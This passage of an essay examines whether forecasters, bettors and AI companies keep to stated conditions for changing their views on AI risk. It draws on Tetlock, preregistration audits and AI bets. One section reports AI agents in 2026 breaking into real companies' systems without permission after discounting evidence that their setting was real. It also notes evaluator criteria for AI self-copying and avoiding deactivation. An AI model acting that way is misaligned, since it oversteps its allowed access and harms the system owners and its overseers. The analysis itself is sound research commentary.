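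For some forecasts, Tetlock also asked experts how likely an outcome was if their own view was right, how likely it was if a rival view was right, and how confident they were in their own view. Given these answers, Bayes' rule determines how much each expert should change their mind once the outcome is known. So Tetlock could judge experts' revisions against their own earlier answers.

Tetlock divided the experts into foxes, who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories, and hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything. After a surprise, foxes revised their estimates by about 59% of the amount their own answers required, and hedgehogs by about 19%. In some exercises, hedgehogs revised in the wrong direction. If the optimist who promised to go from 2% to 5% fell short by the same proportions, the new estimate would be about 3.8% for a fox and 2.6% for a hedgehog.

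One reason may be that few experts thought about rival views unless someone asked them to. When Tetlock analysed their forecasts, he found they had nearly always calculated the odds as if their own view was certainly right. Someone who does that has never worked out what evidence to expect if they were wrong. Hindsight bias, which was weaker in foxes, probably contributed too, because people who misremember their forecasts as right see no error to explain.

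Those who did admit a failed forecast defended themselves by saying they had been almost right, wrong only about the timing, or unlucky. They also said they had made "the right mistake", because it is better to be safe than sorry.

Some of these defences can be true. When Quebec voted on independence from Canada in 1995, the "no" side won by about one percentage point. Anyone who had predicted a "yes" could reasonably say that the close result was evidence of strong separatist feeling. By the same reasoning, people who had confidently predicted a "no" deserved less credit than they would have after a landslide. The experts in Tetlock's study did badly on the third of the four questions, because they often excused their own near misses and almost none of them excused anyone else's.

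Another problem with the defence about timing is that the hedgehogs who used it held opposing ideologies. They said that Tetlock's deadlines were too short and that long-term trends would prove them right, but most of them had to be wrong about those trends. Tetlock also tested the defence about "the right mistake" by adjusting the scoring to allow for deliberate caution, and the hedgehogs still lagged behind. AI pessimists may find this defence especially tempting, because a false alarm seems so much less harmful than extinction. The defence can justify a precaution, but it doesn't justify keeping a credence that the evidence should have lowered.

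People who state conditions about AI might do better than Tetlock's experts. Collins points out that the experts were answering a survey, probably often off the top of their heads, and that nobody would shame them in public for a bad answer. Someone who publishes a condition under their own name has more reason to think first, but also more reason to defend themselves afterwards. Everyone knew who had won the elections in Tetlock's questions, but people can dispute whether an AI agent copied itself "without being told to", which gives them one more excuse.

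### Retreating from the facts

People can also escape contrary evidence by deciding that the question was never about evidence. Justin Friesen, Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay studied this in four experiments published in 2015. In one, 174 Americans who supported or opposed same-sex marriage read what they took to be scientific findings for or against their position. When the findings went against them, people on both sides were more likely to say the issue was a matter of moral opinion rather than fact. In another experiment, when facts threatened religious people's beliefs, they gave reasons for those beliefs that were harder to test.

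People arguing about AI can make the same move. A pessimist whose predicted warning signs don't appear might say that no company has the right to gamble with everyone's lives, and an optimist faced with a worrying incident might say that people should be free to build what they like. These are serious positions, but neither answers the question of how likely a catastrophe is.

In a more encouraging experiment, the researchers reminded some Americans that much of President Obama's record, such as job creation, could be checked against data. Supporters and opponents who got the reminder disagreed about his performance roughly 40% less than those who didn't. So asking what would count as evidence may reduce disagreement even if nobody names a precise condition. But the experiment tested only one reminder on one topic, and the participants had not spent years defending a position in public.

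### When the plan is on public record

Several teams have checked how closely researchers follow the plans they preregister. A British project called COMPare, led by the doctor Ben Goldacre, looked at all 67 clinical trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. On average, the researchers correctly reported 76% of the main outcomes they had promised to measure and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added about five new outcomes per trial without saying these were new.

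Aline Claesen and colleagues (2021) examined 27 studies that had earned a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. Two followed their plans completely. Of the 25 that departed from their plans, one disclosed every change, 15 disclosed some, and nine disclosed none. Olmo van den Akker and colleagues (2023) compared 459 psychology preregistrations with the articles that followed. More than half of the studies left out a planned hypothesis, and more than half added one.

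Many of these changes were probably harmless. Claesen and colleagues note that sticking to a plan is not always possible or even desirable, and they object mainly to changes that readers aren't told about. Van den Akker and colleagues expected the added and altered hypotheses to produce statistically significant results more often than the others, as they would if researchers were replacing failed hypotheses with successful ones. They didn't find enough evidence of such a difference. So researchers often depart from a public plan without saying so, but these audits don't show that they usually do it to look right.

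Stated conditions about AI will probably fare worse. The audited researchers had detailed plans, an official registry, and editors and reviewers who could have compared the plan with the article. Someone who posts a condition online usually has none of these. Publishing the plans also achieved little until someone checked the articles against them, and even that was not always enough. COMPare found problems that needed correcting in 58 of the 67 trials and wrote to the journals about all 58, but the journals published only 23 of the letters.

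### The cult that supposedly doubled down

People who think of AI pessimists as a doomsday cult may have in mind *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), in which the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described a group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that she received messages from aliens. She predicted that a great flood would come on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. Neither the saucers nor the flood came. Martin then said she had received a message that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. According to the book, her followers, who had avoided publicity before, became more convinced than ever and began seeking converts. The case helped to launch Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which concerns the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with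 one another or with their actions, and how they try to relieve it.

*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) uses Festinger's newly opened papers to argue that the book's main claims are false and that its authors knew it. The group had been seeking converts for months before the flood was due, through press releases, magazine articles and long sessions with local teenagers. It fell apart soon after the flood failed to come. Within months, Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick anyone up physically. She went on teaching for decades, and her followers later published 24 volumes of her messages, none of which defends the prophecy.

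The researchers also influenced what they were studying. Martin's group treated Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him "Brother Henry". After the saucers failed to come, he openly criticised Martin's first explanation and walked out. He then came back and announced that his doubts had gone. According to Festinger's notes, Martin cheered up and wrote the message about the light only after Riecken's announcement.

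Kelly's evidence suggests that the researchers did badly on the third question. In early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining their beliefs to a man who had come to sell cemetery plots. On 18 December, Martin spent an hour and a half doing the same with an air force sergeant. The book treats the salesman's visit as part of a period with little recruiting, and the sergeant's as an example of the group's new zeal. A commenter on *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, an online discussion of the paper, said that Festinger's team fit his theory better than the cult did, since the team's prediction failed and they went out and made converts. But if Kelly is right that the researchers knew their claims were false, they were deceiving other people more than themselves.

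Defenders of the theory say it never depended on this case. *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), which Cindy Harmon-Jones co-wrote, points to thousands of later experiments. It adds that Festinger and his colleagues named five conditions under which a failed prophecy would strengthen belief, and never claimed that this always happens or lasts. This answers the first question well, because the exceptions were published in 1956. But Kelly also cites studies of other groups, including Pentecostals, Baha'is and Jehovah's Witnesses, in which failed prophecies mostly weakened conviction or recruitment. So the story gives little reason to expect AI pessimists to become more certain if a predicted disaster doesn't come.

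It is still hard to say whether Martin changed her mind. In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas says Kelly might have paid more attention to how Martin and her closest followers came to believe more deeply in UFOs after the prophecy failed. Kelly answers that only belief in the flood and the rescue matters, since the failed prophecy did not refute the existence of aliens. One of those followers, Charles Laughead, suggested that perhaps "it was our spirits that were lifted". Kelly counts this as backing down, but Flew might have counted it as another qualification.

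A pessimist who predicts an AI disaster by a certain year could likewise drop the date and keep the theory if the year passes without one. This would be fair if the theory had never implied the date. Even then, a pessimist who thought the theory made a disaster by that year more likely should become at least slightly less confident in the theory. Outsiders can judge whether the revision is fair much more easily if the pessimist said at the start which beliefs depended on the date.

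## Whether stated conditions about AI have been kept

Bets on AI are the easiest stated conditions to check, because the bettors usually have to agree on an observation, a deadline and a judge. Forecasters, expert panels and AI companies have also published predictions or promises. The best-documented cases can't show how often people in general keep to what they said, because someone who publishes a bet is probably more willing than most to admit losing it.

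### Two exams for GPT-4

The economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT his autumn 2022 midterm exam in labour economics, and it got a D. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan wrote that at least 95% of new technologies deliver far less than promised, and that enthusiasm for AI looked like mass hysteria to him. In January 2023 he bet against Matthew Barnett, who then worked at the research group Epoch AI and later co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*.

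By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses. The AI gets one attempt at each, and Caplan grades it as he would a student. Barnett wins $500 if the AI gets an A or A-minus on at least five. If Barnett thinks Caplan has graded unfairly, he can appeal to another economist, who can replace the exam with an older one.

Three months later a reader gave the same labour economics exam to GPT-4. GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100, which was well above the 60 needed for an A and would have placed it fourth in the class. Caplan had expected a C that year, a B in three years and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. He first suspected that his blog post about the exam had got into the model's training data. Friends who knew the subject told him it hadn't, but he also checked by giving GPT-4 an exam from a course he had never taught before. He reported in *GPT-4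 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that it got the highest score in the class.

Caplan changed his mind but didn't concede his bet. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, he wrote, "Base rates have clearly failed me," but he still saw a 10 to 15% chance of winning by luck, and he was entitled to wait for the deadline. He also handled his suspicion about the training data well by finding a test that could have disproved it.

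He kept his general rule that 95% of new technologies disappoint, and called GPT-4 an exception. That is reasonable, since the rule allows for exceptions. He stopped applying the rule to AI and became much more hopeful that image software could illustrate his next graphic novel.

### Five pictures

The blogger Scott Alexander's bet went less smoothly. In June 2022, when asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, the image generator DALL-E 2 tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected ordinary progress to fix such mistakes within months. A reader called Vitor thought they showed that these systems have no internal model of the world. He thought that truly solving the problem was probably "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building human-level AI.

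Alexander and his opponent bet $100 on what the best image model could do on 1 June 2025. The model would draw ten pictures for each of five descriptions, including one with a fox and one of a stained-glass picture of a woman with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the five descriptions, one of the ten pictures was correct in every detail. The writer Gwern would settle any disagreement.

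In September 2022 Alexander declared victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Google's Imagen wouldn't draw people, so he had asked for robots instead, and he accepted a robot in a little hat as a farmer. He gave Imagen three out of five. He wrote that the result made him more certain that larger models and normal progress could sometimes solve even very difficult problems.

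Readers objected, and Surge, a company that evaluates AI output, had its own graders check the pictures. They gave Imagen one out of five. The llama had no clear bell on its tail, and the red basketball was closer to orange. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait. If three correct pictures had made him more certain of his wider view, he should have lost some of that added certainty when the score fell to one.

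In January 2024, Surge judged that DALL-E 3 got two of the five scenes right. On 1 June 2025, GPT-4o got all five right on the first attempt, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won the bet. In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander wrote that the graders had probably been right to reject the earlier models, which got some scenes right by coincidence.

Vitor conceded, but complained that Alexander had adjusted the terms, claimed victory, withdrawn the claim and claimed victory again, all without consulting him. In *Open Thread 390*, Alexander agreed that this was bad behaviour and apologised.

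The bet settled much less about what AI understands. Alexander thinks "real understanding" is only the matching of deeper patterns, and he took the result as support. But GPT-4o made mistakes when he asked for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven holding a key. He compared the model to a person trying to remember a long instruction heard once, and admitted that he couldn't prove this. Gary Marcus, in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, granted that Alexander had won on the specific terms but disputed his suggestion that AI had mastered combining parts into wholes. Alexander and Vitor had agreed on which pictures would count, but not on what either would conclude about understanding if the pictures were good.

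### The mathematical olympiad

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, did say what he would conclude. In 2021 he and Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued about whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano gave this less than 8%, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano published the forecasts along with what a gold medal would do to his other views:

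- His credence that transformative AI would arrive by 2040 would go from 25% to perhaps 40%.
- His credence in a "hard takeoff", a sudden jump to very powerful AI, might go from 30% to 50%.
- He would make neither change for a silver or bronze medal.

This is close to the strong form of the norm, since it has an observation, a deadline, rough numbers and a named forecaster. Christiano didn't say what his probabilities would be if no AI won gold, but they follow from the averaging rule. With an 8% chance of gold, his 25% should fall to about 23.7% and his 30% to about 28.3%.

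Christiano also calculated how much the result should change people's trust in him and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had given a gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so after a gold, someone who had trusted both equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much. Without a gold, trust in Christiano relative to Yudkowsky should rise by a factor of only about 1.1, because Christiano had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky 84%. A commenter thought a doubling was far too much, given how little work either man had done on the question. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much, and moved the calculation to a footnote.

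Yudkowsky made no matching promise. The two had looked for an event that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he would take a comparable risk, but they found no clear disagreement that would resolve before "the end of days". Yudkowsky replied that he had named several events he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling over four years at some point before the world ends. Christiano was happy to bet on fast growth, but it was hard to design a bet that Yudkowsky could win much before the end of the world.

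As the deadline approached, traders in an online prediction market on the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, disagreed about the bet's wording. Yudkowsky had once written "by end of 2025", and some traders thought a new model could win by solving an earlier olympiad's problems. Christiano answered that the AI had to exist before the contest it entered. Shortly before the July 2025 contest, someone who was evidently Christiano posted a long comment on the same market explaining how he would judge the result. The AI would have four and a half hours for each day's problems and would get no partial credit, and its makers could not adjust it after seeing the problems. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. He also admitted that a wish to be consistent had helped keep his forecast low.

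According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), both companies' systems then solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for gold. The olympiad's graders marked Google's answers, while OpenAI had three former medallists mark its own. The mathematician Terence Tao declined to comment on any AI result whose method had not been disclosed beforehand. Christiano had already decided how to handle such doubts, and he confirmed that he had lost. Neither system solved the sixth problem, which fits his separate forecast of a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem.

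Christiano has admitted that he lost the bet, but readers would need a new estimate from him to check whether he moved from 25% to 40%, and even then they would have to allow for three years of other evidence. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medal was little news to anyone following the field. Google had said in May that its model had solved a medium-hard problem from that year's American olympiad, and the sixth problem was so hard that failing it ruled out only extremely rapid progress.

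A promised update should happen gradually as the event becomes more probable. On 12 July 2025 the market probability of gold was 45%. If Christiano had agreed with that estimate, and nothing else had changed, his probability of transformative AI by 2040 should already have risen to about 31%. The medal would then have added only the last nine of the promised fifteen percentage points.

### Odds and confidence

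A bet can also mislead people about who is confident. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. Three of the tasks are to produce a Pulitzer-worthy book, an Oscar-worthy screenplay and a Nobel-worthy discovery. Even if AI can do the other seven, it will have to manage at least one of these, and a panel of judges will decide whether it has.

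At those odds, Brundage should expect to come out ahead only if he thinks AI has at least a 91% chance of succeeding. Marcus could expect AI to succeed and still accept the bet, as long as he puts the chance below 91%. A loss for Marcus would therefore be weak evidence that he was wrong about AI, while a loss for Brundage would be strong evidence that he was overconfident.

Barnett had himself underestimated AI before he bet against Caplan. In April 2022 he and Tamay Besiroglu published *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, which challenged people who thought AGI was near. Their tasks included unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything, much like a suggestion Yudkowsky heard at the 2017 conference. In a comment on the prediction market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, someone who appears to be Barnett wrote that his timelines had been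 "simply too long". He added that he hadn't thought carefully about the tasks or noticed that existing trends already implied he would lose. So he could have corrected part of his error in 2022 by examining evidence he already had.

At least one person besides Alexander has claimed a win before the deadline. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* describes a bet of $5,000 against $25,000 on whether there would be a crash by the end of 2026. The person betting against a crash asked for payment early because AI companies had easily met their revenue targets. Early payment is fair only if nothing in the remaining months could still meet the bet's terms for a crash.

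### Forecasts from 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 collected forecasts from 169 people, including superforecasters and experts on particular dangers. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, and AI had done much better than most participants expected. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what AI later achieved.

| What AI was tested on | Experts | Superforecasters |
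|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the mathematical olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

By the method Christiano used, the olympiad result favours the experts over the superforecasters by a factor of 3.7. If all four results were independent, together they would favour the experts by a factor of about 65. That is far too high, because the results aren't independent: someone who underestimates the general pace of AI will get all four wrong.

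The experts had no such advantage in other fields. The Forecasting Research Institute found that both groups expected too much of climate technology, though the superforecasters were less wrong. The superforecasters had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts had expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Expecting less of new technology made the superforecasters more accurate about hydrogen but less accurate about AI, and overall the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did no better than a rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

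The Institute also compared people's accuracy on these questions with their estimates of several long-run risks and found that all the correlations were close to zero. Someone who was badly wrong about the olympiad was therefore about as likely as anyone else to think AI very dangerous or hardly dangerous at all.

Superforecasters would not have broken a promise by keeping a low estimate of catastrophe after these surprises. The tournament's questions about AI's test performance recorded how well they expected AI to do, but not what they would conclude about extinction if it did better. Someone who thought AI was safe because it was weak should have become more worried, but people who thought that nothing could kill everyone had much less reason to.

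### A panel that answers the same question again

The Institute now also surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel every month. In summer 2025 it asked how large an effect AI would have on society by 2040, on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is the technology of a decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is the technology of a century, such as electricity, and Level 9 is the technology of a millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

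The panel answered again in April and May 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely changed. Some individual answers changed much more than the averages, with 15% of participants going up by more than one level and 11% going down by more than one. The other 74% stayed within one level of their first answer.

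The panel's view moved, but not far, during nine months that included the olympiad result. Nobody had said beforehand how far it ought to move, so it's hard to say whether the change was too small. Another answer from the same survey suggests that the panel was still underestimating AI progress. The experts predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long a human expert would need. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported a model that managed 3.1 hours.

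The panel's next survey, in May and June 2026, came closer to stating conditions. Panelists estimated the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it at least matches the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The figures are expert medians, and the overall estimates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

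| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | Overall | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |

The figures for 2050 happen to match the invented optimist's. If the two worlds were the only possibilities, the averaging rule would imply a 25% chance of rapid progress from the 2050 figures and 24% from the 2030 figures, so the answers agree closely. This is only a rough check, because a group's medians need not follow the rule and the real world could fall between the two descriptions. But in 2030 the Institute can ask the panel again and, if progress has been rapid, see whether the experts have moved towards 5%.

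The same survey shows that whether a condition counts as met can depend heavily on its wording. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute decided that this didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. Someone who cared mainly about whether governments would act might reasonably have counted it.

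### Break-ins by AI agents

In 2026, AI agents from several companies entered real computer systems without permission. Anthropic analysed four cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September. It had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had been reckless in discounting evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), a podcast episode reviewing the year's evidence, was finished before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

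None of this clearly met the conditions that sceptics had named in the Forecasting Research Institute's studies. They had said they would take notice if developers had to disable an expensive system because it sought power, or if an AI deliberately swung an election. The best shared question, about METR, resolves yes only if an evaluator concludes that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation in the wild. Breaking into a company's servers could help an AI do these things, but it isn't the same as doing them, and Sourbut still described full escape as hypothetical in October. The question stays open until the end of 2030.

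Even the invented optimist's careful condition, which counted only copying outside any test, would have been hard to apply. Anthropic's cases began as tests and ended on other people's computers, so if one of the models had copied itself there, the optimist and a pessimist could have disagreed about whether it counted.

The break-ins also fit what both sides had already said. Barnett and colleagues had written in 2025 that AI might resist control in some circumstances and that engineers would find and correct the faults. Yudkowsky and Soares had written that developers can't reliably remove unintended behaviour. Such incidents weren't very surprising under either theory, so they do little to show which is right. The trend in break-ins as developers respond would be more informative, since Barnett and colleagues should expect a decline much more confidently than Yudkowsky and Soares do.

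Moody wrote an essay against the word "rogue" after such incidents, as did Archer and Suhendra, but the essays don't show whether their writers came to think a catastrophe more likely. A change of view would be easier to detect among the sceptics from the eight-week project, because their earlier estimates were recorded. Researchers questioned seven of them again for *Conditional Trees*, but before the break-ins. The expert panel's 2026 answers can't replace theirs, because the panel is a different group and its survey defined catastrophe differently. The useful comparison would come from asking the same eleven people the 2023 questions again.

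### Promises by AI companies

AI companies' safety policies contain action triggers. In a typical one, the company names a dangerous ability and says what it will do when a model has that ability.

In 2023 Anthropic first published a policy in which it promised to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safeguards. In February 2026 the company removed its commitments to pause unilaterally, arguing that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would take the lead. This argument is about competitors and is no reason to think the danger is smaller than in 2023. Anthropic already had competitors in 2023 and could have written an exception for them into the original promise.

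In November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers cited the abandoned commitments. More than a thousand people signed within a week, including safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster.

Anthropic treated another trigger differently, applying it early. Its policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and the threshold applies whether the company observes the speed-up or only expects it. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic said in a filing to investors that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had seen in current ones. But a trigger that depends on a company's expectations is hard for outsiders to check. Five days before the filing, METR had published its estimate that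 Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. It had also said that the company's August risk report understated the acceleration. Outsiders could fairly ask why Anthropic's expectations had not met the threshold sooner.

OpenAI also acted before it was sure that a system had crossed a threshold. In July 2025 it applied the safeguards for its "High" level of biological danger to ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer. It said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, its definition of that level. Unlike Anthropic in 2023, OpenAI had by then published an exception. Its April 2025 policy said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI ever uses this exception, it will be acting on a condition it stated in advance.

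The table lists the main bets and promises.

| What they said | Deadline | What has happened | What they said next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan: AI won't get As on five of six midterms | 30 January 2029 | GPT-4 got As on two exams in early 2023 | Changed his view of AI but didn't concede the bet |
| Vitor, against Alexander: AI won't get three of five scenes right | 1 June 2025 | GPT-4o got all five right | Conceded, and objected to Alexander's conduct |
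| Christiano: under 8% for olympiad gold, and 25% to 40% on transformative AI by 2040 if it happens | The 2025 olympiad | Two AI systems reached gold | Confirmed that he had lost the bet |
| Marcus and Brundage: $2,000 against $20,000 on eight of ten tasks | End of 2027 | The deadline is still ahead | Nothing is due yet |
| Median sceptic: 0.1% to 1% if METR or a similar group finds three abilities | End of 2030 | The deadline is still ahead | Nothing is due yet |
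| Anthropic: will pause training if abilities outrun safeguards | None | Anthropic removed its unilateral commitments in February 2026 | Blamed the risk of stopping alone |
| Anthropic: will apply a threshold if AI speeds up AI research, or if it expects this | None | Anthropic declared the threshold met in November 2026 | Cited expected progress |

### Changes of mind that nobody announced in advance

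Many people have changed their minds about AI without first saying what would make them do so. Early in 2026 Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but in November he said he expected it by 2030. A major reason was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics. His explanation is clear and public, so people can argue with it. But without an earlier statement of what he thought progress in mathematics would show, they can't tell whether he changed his forecast too much or too little.

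Other people have also shortened their timelines. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* nearly doubled its probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%. It attributed the change to AI's success at large software tasks whose results are easy to check, and warned that these guesses were unstable. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved his median date for AI that automates coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, three months after the group published its forecasting model. The group tentatively plans to revise its estimates every quarter.

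Regular revisions make an old estimate harder to forget, though they don't require a forecaster to state in advance what would change their mind. They can also expose a mistake that no single revision would. For example, a forecaster who moves the date closer every quarter and expects to do so again next quarter should make that change now.

Deep Dish is a blog by a former AI "doomer" who published an essay explaining why he had changed his mind. His main argument was that AGI will need a very different kind of algorithm from today's language models, which he doesn't expect to become true agents. Hundreds of people responded, and in *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom* he gave up part of his case. He had compared a badly behaved AGI to a human serial killer, and readers replied that serial killers don't think at the speed of a computer. Some of his allies said that an AGI would still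 have to wait for experiments in the physical world, but he found this less convincing than before. He admitted that he had no proof that an AGI would be no more dangerous than a human psychopath.

He kept his main argument, though he called his account of what makes something an agent "more like a strong hunch". As evidence, he noted that AI agents do worse on messy tasks, which most real tasks are, and still struggled to order a burrito, though he acknowledged that they were improving on messy tasks. 80,000 Hours lists the gap in performance between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest open questions about when AGI will arrive. He could turn his hunch into a condition by saying which messy tasks an agent would have to do, and how reliably, before he started worrying again.

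## Whether committing in advance distorts inquiry

Stating in advance what would change one's mind is open to several objections. Suppose Deep Dish published a list of messy tasks that would make him worry if AI agents could do them. He might become a worse judge of agents because he started defending the list or watched only for the tasks on it. A good argument might change his mind before any agent managed the tasks, a company might train an agent on exactly those tasks, or he might pick tasks that no agent will ever do.

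### Defending a public position

People who have taken a stand in public may put most of their effort into justifying it. If stating an update condition is a way of taking a stand, it could make people more stubborn.

In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (1989), Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger asked 325 people about four disputed policies, including the death penalty and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some wrote down their thoughts on each policy and then marked their position on a scale, while others marked their position first. The researchers promised some participants anonymity and told the rest to expect a recorded conversation in which they would have to justify their positions to a liberal, a conservative or someone whose views they didn't know.

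Scorers then rated the complexity of the written thoughts from 1 to 7. Someone who only called the death penalty barbaric got a 1, while someone who thought some crimes deserved it but worried about executing an innocent person got a 3.

| Whom they expected to answer to | Average score, thoughts first | Average score, position first |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
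| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Expecting to face someone whose views they didn't know made people think in more complex ways if they had not yet taken a position, and in simpler ways if they had. Taking a position anonymously made no significant difference. A forecaster who publishes a number and expects to defend it is therefore in much the same situation as the people who thought most simply.

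But the researchers didn't give participants any new evidence, so the study doesn't show that these people would have refused to change their minds. A complex answer isn't necessarily more accurate, either. According to a review by the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, having to answer for their judgements can also improve people's probability estimates and make them take contrary evidence more seriously.

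Barry Staw's research on business decisions raises a similar worry. In 1976 he asked 240 students to imagine that they ran a company's finances. Some chose which of two divisions would get $10 million, saw five years of results, and then split another $20 million between the two. Others made only the second decision, after reading that someone else had made the first. Students gave the most to a division when they had chosen it themselves and it had done badly. Staw called this escalation of commitment, and thought people were trying to justify their first choice.

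Later studies support only part of this. Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, repeated the experiment with 400 people. Those who had chosen a division gave it an average of $11.5 million if it had done well and $8.4 million if it had done badly, so they did respond to bad news. But people who had not made the first choice gave the failing division only $7.0 million. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no escalation among 365 people, who put more money into the more promising option. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, found that people reacted differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and they had made the original investment. People are probably somewhat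 slow to abandon their own choices, but they don't reliably put more money into failing ones.

An update condition also differs from the positions in these studies because it commits a person to changing their mind. After a copying incident, the optimist who promised to go from 2% to 5% would have to justify staying at 2%. Staw's later work suggests this kind of commitment can help. In *Deescalation Strategies*, Simonson and Staw (1992) compared several ways of getting people to give up on losing projects. One of the three most effective was having them set minimum targets and plan to change policy if the project fell short.

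It may matter who writes the rule, though. In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, Boulding and colleagues (1997) ran experiments in which senior executives decided whether to drop a failing product. Having the executives write their own stopping rule at launch did little. Committing them to a predetermined rule worked better, as did handing the decision to someone new, but neither completely removed the bias toward keeping the product. Like action triggers, these rules were also about what to do, and people may find it easier to cancel a product than to admit they were wrong about the world.

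The optimist has also published the 2% estimate, which, like any published conclusion, can become harder to revise. This probably happened to Christiano, who admitted that his olympiad forecast had stayed low partly because he wanted to be consistent.

A public change of mind can also be insincere. In an interview in Government Executive (2017), Tetlock described "elastic-band shifts", in which people move towards their audience's view and snap back once the audience has gone. An optimist who publicly moved from 2% to 5% might return to 2% a month later.

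### Evidence that nobody listed

People can only write conditions about possibilities they have thought of. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, call this "limited awareness", and it is a problem for Bayesian theory. Under conditionalization, the optimist should adopt P(H given E) after learning E, but if the optimist had never thought of E, there was no such probability to adopt.

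The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule that becoming aware of a new possibility should not change the relative probabilities of the old ones. Suppose someone in 2005 gave a 60% chance that the first powerful AI would follow rules written by programmers, and a 40% chance that it would learn by trial and error in simulated worlds. Then a friend suggests a program that learns by predicting the next word in vast amounts of text. If the person gives this idea 50%, the other two fall to 30% and 20% under the rule, keeping their ratio at three to two.

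Steele and Stefánsson take up the problem in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*. According to a summary of a talk on the work at Stockholm University, Karni and Vierø's rule is not right in general, and Steele and Stefánsson defend a more restricted one. Someone might doubt the rule because, in the example, thinking about the friend's suggestion could make the person realise how much a machine might learn from data. Trial and error would then seem more promising compared with handwritten rules, so the ratio should change.

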